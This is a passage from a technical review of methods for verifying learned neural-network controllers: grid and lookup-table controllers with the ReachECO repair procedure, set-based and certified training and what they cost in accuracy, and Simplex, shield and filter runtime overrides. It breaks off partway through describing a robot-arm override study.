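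Kresse and colleagues describe several related methods. Trainify, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a controller on a coarse grid and checks it. If the check fails, Trainify divides the cells further and trains again. A later method puts a linear formula in each region instead of a constant action, which allows larger regions.

Holding one action per cell limits how precisely a controller can settle an unstable plant, and training cannot remove this limit. The plant from the discussion of smoothness, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.1u, is an example. If u has the constant value c throughout a cell, x stays put only at −c/2. From any other state in the cell, x moves 20 per cent further from that point at each step until it leaves the cell. The controller can keep x within a small range around zero, but x settles exactly only from isolated starting states. Smaller cells near the target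 narrow this range.

Because their actions can jump at a boundary, these controllers avoid the obstacle problem that continuous controllers have. However, de Priester and colleagues found that sensor errors near a boundary can still lead to the wrong action. A proof that allows for such errors must also consider the actions of neighbouring cells.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert developed a version of this design that contains no ordinary neurons. Their Differentiable Weightless Controllers compute an action in four stages:

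1. Compare each input with 63 thresholds and record a 1 for every threshold it reaches. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, an input of 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0.
2. Pass these bits through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so it needs only 64 stored answers.
3. Count the ones among the outputs assigned to each action.
4. Convert each count to an action with a final table.

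The result is a Boolean circuit, which a cheap programmable chip can run in two or three clock cycles. Two states in the same cell reach the same thresholds and produce the same bits, so the circuit takes the same action in both. The thresholds are closer together near the average value of each input, where most readings fall.

A lookup table has no gradient, so training uses an estimate of how the output would change if the input bits were different. This lets standard reinforcement learning adjust the table entries and choose which bits each table takes as input. Kresse and Lampert trained ten controllers for each of the five simulated robots from their low-precision work and compared them with the full-precision networks from that work. The results table gives median returns.

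| Task | Full-precision network | 1,024 tables per layer | Change | 256 tables per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 | +2% | 4,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 | +11% | 3,300 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 4,600 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 | −2% | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 | −35% | 7,100 |

With 1,024 tables per layer, the lookup-table controllers matched or beat the networks on three tasks and nearly matched them on Humanoid. The differences on those four tasks are small compared with the variation between training runs. On HalfCheetah, the robot still runs with the lookup-table controllers, but clearly more slowly. The middle half of these controllers scored between 7,100 and 7,900, compared with 10,100 to 11,900 for the middle half of the networks.

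Kresse and Lampert think that HalfCheetah needs more capacity than the other tasks. More tables could help by allowing finer actions or by letting the controller distinguish more situations. They favour the second explanation because earlier low-precision networks did well on this task with only eight levels per action. They then trained a version with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, and its median return rose above 10,300, recovering about 70 per cent of the loss. The experiment does not show whether the extra tables or the extra thresholds mattered more, since both were added together.

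Kresse and Lampert did not verify the closed loop for any of the five robots. The returns therefore show that controllers of this form can perform well on hard tasks, but not that controllers performing this well can be verified. Manganaris and colleagues warn that the growing complexity that made learned robot controllers practical also seems to limit confidence in them. HalfCheetah may be a small example, because the change that recovered most of the return also made the grid much finer.

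### Turning a failed proof into a repair

If verification fails, the designer can retrain the controller, but retraining may change its behaviour everywhere and introduce new faults. If the controller has one action per cell, the designer can instead change only the cells that cause the failure.

Kresse and colleagues built a procedure for this called ReachECO. Because the wrong action may come many steps before the violation, ReachECO searches backward as well as forward:

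1. Compute the reachable set forward, one control step at a time, until some part of it could become unsafe.
2. Look for a different action in the cell where that part began the step.
3. If no available action is safe, go back one more step and look for an action there that leaves a safe way forward.
4. Record every safe choice found as a constraint on the controller.
5. Choose one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, staying close to the original controller, and resume verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

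The fifth step is needed because repairs can conflict. One failure might require a cell to steer left while another requires the same cell to steer right. An optimisation solver searches for a combination that satisfies every constraint. If there is none, ReachECO goes further back.

If every available action from a region leads to failure, ReachECO adds the region to a losing set and treats entering it as a failure from then on, so it doesn't repeat the same long search.

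Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and that any controller it certifies is safe under the plant model. ReachECO finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, the reachability calculation is precise enough to confirm it, and the solver does not run out of time. Otherwise it returns "unknown".

### Cruise control

The first test was a simplified cruise-control task with two state variables, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. The car ahead moves at a constant speed, and the specification only forbids a collision. The cars can change their relative speed at up to 100 m/s², about ten times what real brakes can do, so at a closing speed of 40 m/s the follower can stop within 8 metres instead of about 80.

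Kresse and colleagues trained five lookup-table controllers, which crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of test runs. ReachECO repaired and certified all five. The certified starting set covered about 96 per cent of the states within 100 metres in which the approaching car could still avoid a crash. The proofs hold for all time because the reachable set eventually stopped growing. If every state possible at the next step is already in the set, and every move from the set is safe, no later step can be unsafe.

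The mean return rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Most of the gain probably came from avoiding crashes, each of which lost 2,000 points, so the rise does not mean that verifiability improved performance by more than half. A better baseline would be an ordinary network trained or repaired until it no longer crashed, but Kresse and colleagues report no return for one.

The table compares how much each repair method that ended in a proof changed the controller. All of these methods used the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable. The retraining methods repeatedly verified the controller and trained it on the failures.

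| Method | Controller | Average time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Lookup tables | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining | Lookup tables | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining | ReLU network | 1,760 s | 48% |

ReachECO can also work without being given that set. With full braking as the only alternative it tried, it then took 19 seconds and changed the action in 13 per cent of states. Allowing 11 different actions made the search infeasible at this distance, because some repairs required searching at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 choices at each of 11 steps give about 285 billion sequences. The method therefore benefits greatly from an engineer who already knows what a safe response looks like.

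### Docking a spacecraft and steering a car

The docking task uses the same plant and speed limit as the competition benchmark that CORA and JuliaReach left unresolved. But Kresse and colleagues allowed starting positions up to 120 metres away in each direction, rather than 106, and required the craft to obey the limit until it docked, rather than for 40 seconds. The slowest runs took more than 850 control steps.

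They trained three lookup-table controllers, and ReachECO certified all of them. The returns in the table are averages over 1,000 test runs.

| Controller | Return before repair | Return after repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 2.99 | 2.99 | None | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

The competition's tanh network had a return of 3.10, so the certified controllers' returns were 1 to 3 per cent lower, which is within the normal variation between runs. This is one of the few comparisons in which the verifiable controller has a completed proof and was tested on the same task as an ordinary network.

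However, the return and the proof cover different starting positions. The test runs began on a circle 130 metres from the target, and only about 7 per cent of that circle lies inside the certified set. The second controller broke the speed limit in 4.4 per cent of the runs from this circle, but never in tests that started inside the certified set.

These proofs do not solve the competition's problem, which requires a proof for its own network, but they suggest that the network was a large part of the difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set grew out of control within 40 steps. ReachECO followed a wider starting set for more than 20 times as many steps, even though it stores its sets as simple boxes, which are less precise than CORA's polynomial zonotopes. The network may not explain the whole difference, because the grid also forces ReachECO to split the set very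 finely, which tightens its bounds on the plant as well.

The third controller broke the speed limit in about a quarter of test runs from the certified starting set, so it needed the most repairs. These repairs changed its behaviour in only 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the grid. But describing them on a chip took a circuit of about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as large as the controller itself.

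The last task was to steer a car past two obstacles, with four state variables and a grid of 40,000 cells. The original controller did not crash in any of 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO certified the car after 42 seconds, changing only the steering in 39 cells. The test runs almost never reached some of these cells. The original actions there may have caused rare crashes that the tests missed, or they may have been safe and the computed reachable set too large. In the second case, the designer changed a good action only to make the proof work.

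### How many cells a verifier can handle

The number of cells limits this approach to controllers with few inputs. With 63 thresholds, each input has 64 intervals, so a controller with d inputs has 64^d cells. Four inputs give about 17 million cells, which a computer can store. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and therefore about 5 × 10³⁰ cells. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 160 trillion years.

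The larger HalfCheetah controller has 255 thresholds per input, which give 256¹⁷ cells, about 17 billion times as many as the smaller one. On Humanoid, the lookup-table controllers used about 275 of the 376 inputs on average. Even if each of those inputs had only one threshold, there would be about 6 × 10⁸² cells.

A verifier does not need to visit every cell. BBReach and ReachECO compute a cell's action only when the reachable set enters that cell, so the size of the reachable set matters more than the size of the grid. The table compares the whole grid with a box of states that spans four cells along each input.

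| Inputs | Cells in the grid | Cells in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 4 | 17 million | 256 |
| 12 | 5 × 10²¹ | 17 million |
| 17 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 17 billion |

Following the reachable set makes verification easy for a controller with four inputs. With 12 inputs, the box enclosing that set contains as many cells as the entire grid does with four. With 17 inputs, the verifier would need to push 17 billion pieces through the plant equations at every control step. Even a box smaller than a single cell can cross a cell boundary in every dimension, and with 17 inputs it would then touch 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, cells.

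The method therefore works best when the reachable set stays narrow. A controller that draws nearby trajectories together helps, as does a starting set in which only a few numbers are uncertain. Wide starting sets, disturbances and loose bounds on the plant all spread the set over more cells. Merging boxes within a cell stops their number from growing without limit, but the merged box can include states that neither original contained. If a merge seems to have caused a failure, ReachECO undoes it, which takes extra time. Its three test plants had at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the most important remaining challenge.

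A designer can reduce the number of cells by using fewer thresholds, but the controller then reacts more coarsely. A decision tree is often better because it places boundaries only where the action needs to change. The tree for the simplified Pong game had 16 regions for five state variables, while a grid with 63 thresholds per variable would have about a billion cells.

The HalfCheetah tree had 4,879 leaves, so a verifier would have to consider at most 4,879 actions at a time. But Bastani and colleagues gave no proof for it, and an explicit controller does not simplify the robot's motion or its contacts with the ground.

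## Training an ordinary network to be easier to verify

A designer can keep an ordinary ReLU network and train it so that a verifier can bound its outputs tightly, instead of switching to a lattice, tree or lookup table. This is possible because two networks of the same shape can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how tightly a verifier can bound their outputs.

Take the earlier network for the small MPC, which applies −x/2 limited to between −1 and 1. Its two neurons sit side by side:

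u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

Two neurons in sequence give the same action for every x:

u = 1 − max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − x/2)).

Suppose x lies between −3 and 3 and a tool tracks only ranges. It computes that u lies between −1.5 and 1.5 for the side-by-side version, and between −1 and 1, which is exact, for the sequential version. A network with two layers of two neurons can implement either version, and both achieve the same return. Ordinary training therefore does not favor the version with tight bounds unless the designer includes the bounds in the training objective.

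### Training on sets instead of points

Standard training adjusts the weights using one input at a time. Set-based training replaces each input with the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it, then encloses everything the network could output over that set. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, store this enclosure as a zonotope and minimise

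(1 − τ) E(c) + (τ/ε) R.

Here c is the centre of the enclosure, E(c) is the ordinary training error at that centre, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between E and R. R measures the size of the enclosure as the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in the zonotope's generators, divided by the number of outputs. Reducing E moves the enclosure towards the right answer, and reducing R pulls every possible output towards the centre.

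R falls when the network's true output varies less over the set or when the relaxation error shrinks, since every undecided neuron adds a generator. The training can therefore make the network both less sensitive and easier to bound.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to controllers. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return Q of taking an action in a state s. They then adjust the controller to increase

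Q(s, c) − (η/ε)(ln w₁ + … + ln w_m),

where c is the centre of the enclosed actions, w₁ to w_m are the widths of the enclosure along each of the m actions, and η sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments η and ε are both 0.1, so halving any width adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the objective. The gain is the same whether the width falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. The pressure towards a less responsive controller therefore never fades, and only the critic's estimate works against it.

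Certified training goes further by using the verifier's own bounds as the training objective. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues consider a specification of the form g(x) ≥ 0 for every state in a region, such as the condition that a Lyapunov function decreases. They cut the region into boxes, compute a lower bound gᵢ on g over each box, and minimise the average of

max(0, −gᵢ).

If this average reaches zero, g is non-negative everywhere in the region, which proves the condition. If training cannot lift the bound for some box, the method splits the box and continues. Gradients can pass through the whole calculation because linear relaxation uses only differentiable steps such as matrix multiplications. On a planar quadrotor, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for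 Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly trains and verifies barrier functions together.

### Why adversarial training is not enough

Adversarial training also prepares a network for input errors, but it uses individual bad inputs. At each step, an attack follows gradients to find an input within ε on which the network does badly, and the network trains on that input. This makes later attacks less likely to succeed but does little to shrink the enclosure that a verifier computes.

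Koller and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a set-trained one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network withstood attack on 98.4 per cent of the test images, but their verifier, which made a single zonotope pass per image without splitting, could not prove any of these answers robust. The set-trained network withstood attack on 97.5 per cent of the images, and the same verifier proved its answers robust on 96 per cent. A slower verifier would probably have proved some of the adversarially trained network's answers robust too.

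The adversarially trained network had an estimated Lipschitz constant about 36,000 times smaller than the set-trained network's, but its output enclosures were about 150 times as large. So a network can be smoother by this measure but much harder to verify.

Wendl and colleagues found the same pattern in control. Controllers trained against a particular attack outperformed standard ones under that attack, but their guaranteed performance was no better when reachability analysis covered all possible errors.

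### Keeping neurons from changing sign

A designer can also target the undecided neurons directly. In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues proposed adding the following penalty to the training loss for each neuron, where the neuron's input lies between l and u:

−tanh(1 + lu).

The penalty is close to 1 when the range extends well to both sides of zero, as from −2 to 2, and close to −1 when the range lies well to one side, as from 1 to 3. Training can reduce it by narrowing the range or by moving it away from zero. In tests on image classifiers, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from removing weights.

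How much capability this sacrifices depends on the size of the sets used in training. If no neuron changes sign over a set, the whole network is linear there. The MPC above has kinks at −2 and 2, so applying the penalty over the full range from −3 to 3 would push the network towards a straight line, which cannot imitate the MPC. If the designer instead applies the penalty to sets 0.1 wide, only a few of the 60 sets that cover the range touch a kink. The penalty then has little effect on the function overall, but makes most sets of that size easy to bound. However, the verifier may have to split its own sets until they are about as small.

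### Two navigation controllers of the same shape

The 2026 tool competition includes a direct comparison of two training methods on the same task. A simplified robot starts at rest within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) along each axis. After six seconds it must be within 0.5 of the origin along each axis, without having entered a square obstacle that lies across the direct route. Both controllers have two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and act every 0.2 seconds, but one was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues call the set-based method "adversarial training", although it updates the weights using whole sets.

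| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | 33 s |

CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, mainly because it could verify the standard one only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach also split the set into fewer pieces for the set-trained controller, 25 instead of 640, but was only six times faster. It analyses the pieces in parallel, so having few of them may leave much of the hardware idle. In Akinwande and colleagues' tests, changing the network's size affected verification time much less.

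CORA may have gained so much partly because the training method suits it. Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed both, and both use forms of zonotope. But CROWN-Reach, which bounds the network differently, also benefited. Wendl and colleagues tested a similar pair of navigation controllers with a fourth kind of tool, NNV, which verified the set-trained controller in 32 minutes but could not verify the standard one. The evidence is still narrow, because the competition has only one controller of each kind, and two training runs can differ by chance.

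### What the set-trained controllers give up

Sasaki and colleagues report no returns for the navigation pair. Both controllers meet the specification, but one may take a longer route or arrive later.

Wendl and colleagues tested set-trained controllers on the navigation task, a pendulum and two simplified quadrotors, and computed a guaranteed lower limit on the return. They took the lowest reward that any state in the reachable set could give at each control step, then added these rewards up over the run. The limit can be low because the controller performs badly or because the tool's bounds are loose.

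Set-trained controllers could still be verified with errors in the state readings up to nine times as large as standard controllers could tolerate. But with small errors or none, they sometimes performed worse. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the set-trained controller flew more slowly and reached its target later. Increasing η lowered the guaranteed return slightly when readings were exact and raised it when errors were large. Very high values slowed learning or kept it from finding a good controller.

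Part of this loss comes from penalising the actions directly. Wendl and colleagues also tried penalising the spread of the critic's estimates, which lets the action vary as long as the estimated return does not. Mixing the two penalties recovered performance at small errors while keeping much of the benefit at large ones. But every set then has to pass through the critic as well, and training took about four to five times as long as standard training. With only the action penalty, it took less than twice as long on the three small tasks they timed.

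Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a harder test. Training worked but took nearly eight times as long as usual. No available tool could compute the robot's reachable sets, so the controllers could not be verified. The set-trained controllers held up better against the attacks that Wendl and colleagues tried, but adversarial training can also provide that kind of evidence.

### A "more robust" controller that breaks its specification

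A controller can resist errors in its inputs and still be unsafe. The competition has another pair of controllers, for a double pendulum, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". Both learned by imitation. CROWN-Reach proved the less robust controller safe in 67 seconds and JuliaReach did so in 14 minutes, while CORA's result was inconclusive. All three tools proved the more robust controller unsafe. When both angles and both rates of rotation start at 1.3, the highest permitted value, the pendulum violates the specification within 18 control steps.

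The two controllers had to meet different specifications, though:

| | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range for every state variable | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Duration | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Control step | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |

The specification for the more robust controller leaves the arm much less room to move. An arm that starts at 1.3 radians and keeps rotating at 1.3 radians per second passes 1.5 radians after 0.15 seconds, but takes 0.54 seconds to pass 2 radians. Sasaki and colleagues do not report either controller's result on the other's specification, so these results do not show that robustness made control worse. They do show why a designer should check the specification itself even when a controller is labelled robust. For example, a controller that always applies zero torque is perfectly insensitive to its readings but lets the pendulum fall.

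### The accuracy cost in image classification

Researchers have measured the trade-off between provability and capability most thoroughly in image classifiers. One standard test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image would change the network's answer. In the most common version of the test, each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its full range.

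Koller and colleagues trained the same six-layer network in four ways. Interval training computes a range for each output and trains on the worst case within those ranges. SABR does the same for a smaller box inside the permitted set of inputs, which gives tighter bounds. The last column counts only proofs from a single zonotope pass.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
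| Adversarial | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| Set-based | 64% | 55% | 38% |
| SABR | 54% | 48% | 40% |
| Interval | 47% | 42% | 37% |

The adversarially trained network is the fairest baseline because its training also sacrificed some ordinary accuracy for resistance to changes. Compared with it, the set-trained network lost 19 percentage points of ordinary accuracy but gained proofs for 38 per cent of the images. On the much easier MNIST digits, the loss was only 0.6 points. On TinyImageNet, which has many more categories, set-based training lowered accuracy from 28 to 17 per cent and still produced almost no proofs. Harder tasks therefore seem to require a greater sacrifice of accuracy for each gain in verifiability.

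These CIFAR-10 figures overstate the loss in accuracy, because slower verifiers can prove robustness for far more images. In 2022, Mark Müller and colleagues reported that a seven-layer network trained with their method, SABR, reached 79 per cent ordinary and 63 per cent certified accuracy when checked by a verifier that splits the problem into smaller parts. With permitted changes of 8/255, the figures were 52 and 35 per cent. Networks trained only for ordinary accuracy exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10.

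More recent work tries to recover accuracy through distillation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) both use a teacher that resists attacks but is hard to verify to help train a verifiable network. The latter reports gains as large as those from the best earlier algorithms, but needs extra training or verification time. It also notes that networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds give the best results at 8/255, so ordinary ReLU networks lose some of their accuracy at that level because of the choice of method.

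### What interval and convex bounds can certify

Theorems about bounding methods help to explain why verifiable networks lose accuracy. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are nearly exact over every box. In principle, then, a designer who relies on interval bounds can still have a controller very close to any continuous one. But that network may be large, and training may not find it.

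Exact bounds are a different matter. Take the function |x|, which a network with one hidden layer can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds give an upper limit of 2, although the true maximum is 1. No other choice of weights in a network with one hidden layer gives exact bounds here, for the following reason:

1. The interval method adds up the largest contribution that each neuron can make.
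2. The total is exact only if all the contributions are largest at the same point.
3. |x| is largest at both −1 and 1, so every contribution would have to be largest at both ends.
4. A single ReLU's contribution only ever rises or only ever falls as x increases, so it can be largest at both ends only if it is constant.
5. A sum of constants cannot equal |x|.

Linear relaxation handles |x| exactly, but it too has limits when a function has two inputs. In 2023, Baader and different colleagues studied the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU. They proved that no ReLU network computing the simple function max(x, y) has exact bounds over every box under this relaxation. For example, when x and y are both between 0 and 1, writing the function as y + max(0, x − y) gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

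These limits apply to a single pass over the whole input region, without splitting it. Cutting the square into four reduces the upper bound from 1.5 to 1.25, and each further round of such cuts halves the remaining error. Training for tight one-pass bounds may therefore push the network away from a good function that could have been verified by splitting. In that case, the loss of accuracy comes from the bounding method rather than from requiring the network to be verified.

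Koller and colleagues' tests on MNIST support this explanation. They kept the set-based loss and changed only how they enclosed the outputs during training. Switching from intervals to their zonotopes reduced the share of misclassified test images from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent and raised the share with a proof from 95.4 to 96.1 per cent. Tighter bounds do not always help. On photographs of house numbers, interval training led to proofs for 47 per cent of images, compared with 40 per cent for set-based training with zonotopes, although the two methods also used different losses.

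### From images to control loops

The classification results probably overstate how much capability a small controller must give up to be verifiable. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so halving the range of every input would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The navigation controller has four inputs, and only two of them are uncertain at the start. A verifier can split those two ranges finely, which is how CORA and CROWN-Reach verified even the standard controller. Training a small controller for tight bounds may therefore save hours of computing without determining whether it can be verified.

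Tight bounds matter more in a control loop than for a single image, though, because errors compound, so a modest improvement at each step can decide whether the proof succeeds. If training reduces a tool's overestimate from 20 to 5 per cent per step, the bound after the navigation task's 30 steps is 4.3 times too wide instead of 237 times.

Control also differs from classification in what a good output looks like. A classifier should give the same answer for every image in the set, so shrinking its output set agrees with the task. A controller has to respond to the state, and an unstable plant may need a strong response. Take the earlier plant,

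x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.1u,

and suppose that each reading of x can be off by up to 0.1. With u equal to −3 times the reading, the reading error spreads the action over a range 0.6 wide, and x eventually stays within 0.3 of zero. With u equal to −12 times the reading, the range of actions is 2.4 wide, but x stays within 0.12 of zero. The controller with the wider action set keeps the plant in a much smaller set of states, so penalising the width of the actions would favour the wrong controller.

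A better training target for such plants would be the width of the reachable set after one or more control steps, because it includes the plant's reaction to the controller. This takes more computation, since every training step must propagate sets through the plant equations as well as the network. The immrax tool lets gradients pass through the entire reachability calculation, which makes this kind of training possible. The competition's navigation pair covers only training on the network's outputs, so it does not show how much more a designer could gain by training on the closed loop.

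## Leaving the controller unverified and proving a fallback

A designer can also leave the learned controller unrestricted and unverified, and prove that a simpler mechanism will override it in time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The instructor only has to take over while a crash is still avoidable, and doesn't need to predict everything the learner might do.

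### When the override must act

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at a rate of at most a, and they take effect t seconds after the override decides to use them. The car travels vt metres in that time and another v²/2a metres while braking, so the switch must occur while

gap > vt + v²/2a.

At 30 m/s, with a = 8 m/s² and t = 0.5 seconds, the car needs 71 metres to stop. If the learned controller could still be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the half-second, the car needs 77 metres, so the calculation has to assume the worst action the controller could take. At 30 m/s, even immediate full braking is too late once the gap is below 56 metres.

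*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it obeys every safety constraint, and as recoverable if the fallback, starting there, can keep the system safe. For the car, every positive gap is admissible, but a gap is recoverable only if it exceeds v²/2a. The extra margin vt keeps the car recoverable until the brakes take effect.

The safety proof has to establish two things:

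- From every recoverable state, the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states.
- Whenever the override lets the learned controller act, the system stays in recoverable states until the fallback can next take over.

A system that starts in a recoverable state then remains safe whatever the network does, even if its outputs are random.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but unproved controller, a simple proven one, and a rule for switching between them. At each control step:

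1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The system predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is recoverable, the system applies the action.
4. If not, the proven controller takes over.
5. Once the state is well inside the recoverable region, the capable controller gets control back.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design lacks the fifth step. After one switch, the proven controller keeps control for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm ends the benefit of the learned controller. Their version returns control to the learned controller and also retrains the network after it proposes an unsafe action.

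The proven controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

But the capable controller can operate only in states from which the proven one can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, computed these states for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Their model has two state variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading error. They divided the states into cells and used a reachability tool to find the cells from which the robot returns to the path without straying more than a metre. This took about 100 minutes for each proven controller.

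They then paired a slow proven controller, which can recover from more states, with a faster one. In simulations with an injected steering fault, the unproved controller could take the robot an average of 44 centimetres off its path before the override had to act when both were available, compared with 41 or 39 centimetres with only one of them.

Checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) propose in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. According to Jäger and colleagues, designs of this kind check whole sequences of commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long. The fallback can then be a neural network too, and Mehmood and colleagues use networks to prevent collisions within groups of simulated F-16 aircraft.

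### Shields and filters

A shield blocks individual actions instead of handing over control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to do this. The shield can give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the controller chose and replace it if it is unsafe.

Computing a shield requires a model of the plant, usually with a finite number of states and a probability for each outcome. The method in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state, meaning the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if all later actions are as safe as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In one test, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps it. A low threshold does not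 ensure a low risk for the whole run, because ten actions with a risk of 0.5 per cent each can add up to nearly 5 per cent.

A filter changes the proposed action as little as a barrier condition requires. At each step it finds the action u that minimises

|u − proposed action|², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state),

where h is the barrier function and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast h may fall.

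For the car, h can be the gap minus v²/2a. At 30 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, h is 3.75. With γ = 0.2 and a control step of 0.1 seconds, h may fall by at most 0.75 in the next step, but it would fall by 3 if the car held its speed. The filter therefore brakes at about 6 m/s². If the learned controller is already braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing.

Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out motors and brakes. The filter's optimisation problem may also have no solution, or take too long to solve. Mixing the two controllers' actions gives smoother control but is hard to prove safe. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average steers straight into it.

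### Interventions and forbidden states

An override reduces capability by changing some of the learned controller's actions and by keeping the system out of states from which the fallback is not proven to recover. The intervention rate measures only the share of control steps in which the override changes an action.

The forbidden states depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. At 50 metres from the obstacle, the braking rule forbids speeds above 24.6 m/s if the designer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². If the designer assumes only 4 m/s², in case the road is wet, the limit falls to 18.1 m/s, and the car has to obey that limit on dry roads too. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025) reduces this kind of restriction with shields that permit more actions as the system gathers knowledge during operation. When the system infers that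 knowledge from data, the safety guarantee is probabilistic.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal filter doesn't reduce the highest return a safe controller can earn. Such a filter blocks only actions that could take the system out of the largest set of states in which some controller can keep it safe forever. The best safe controller never takes those actions, so it earns the same return with or without the filter. Any other controller becomes safe when combined with the filter, so it can't earn more than the best safe one. Training with the filter in place can therefore reach the best safe return if the training algorithm converges.

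A controller that ignores the specification may still earn more reward. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing a safety filter doesn't scale beyond six state variables. Practical filters therefore cover a smaller region of the state space or rely on approximations.

In tests of a practical filter, a simulated car had to drive to a goal between pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback's actions, and accepts the proposal only if the car can come to a safe stop. The car never broke the safety rules in five training runs of each task. On the goal task, its final return matched that of a car trained without a filter, and on the circling task it was higher because the filter prevented crashes that would have wasted training time.

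### Training with the override in place

*FAITH* reports a lower return when a network trains without the override, because the network does not learn to work with it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) adds that an intervention can push a robot trained on demonstrations into states that the demonstrations rarely covered.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with training through a filter, which it calls action aliasing. If the highest safe acceleration is 2 m/s², the filter turns proposals of 3, 5 and 10 into the same action with the same reward, so training gets no signal that 3 is closer to being safe. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. In the paper's tests, the penalty generally helped in balancing a pendulum or a quadrotor, where safe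 actions are also good ones. With one of the two training algorithms, it slightly lowered the return on a navigation task whose shortest routes pass close to obstacles.

A shield can also help when training data is scarce. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded controllers did better than unshielded ones on small datasets and about equally well on large ones.

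### Results with and without the override

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured the effect of an override on simulated robot arms controlled by large networks, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The override first runs each proposed movement in an exact copy of the simulator. If the movement would break a rule, for example by pushing the wrong object, the override simulates 15 alternatives from the same network. If all of them are unsafe, it tries two short lifting motions.

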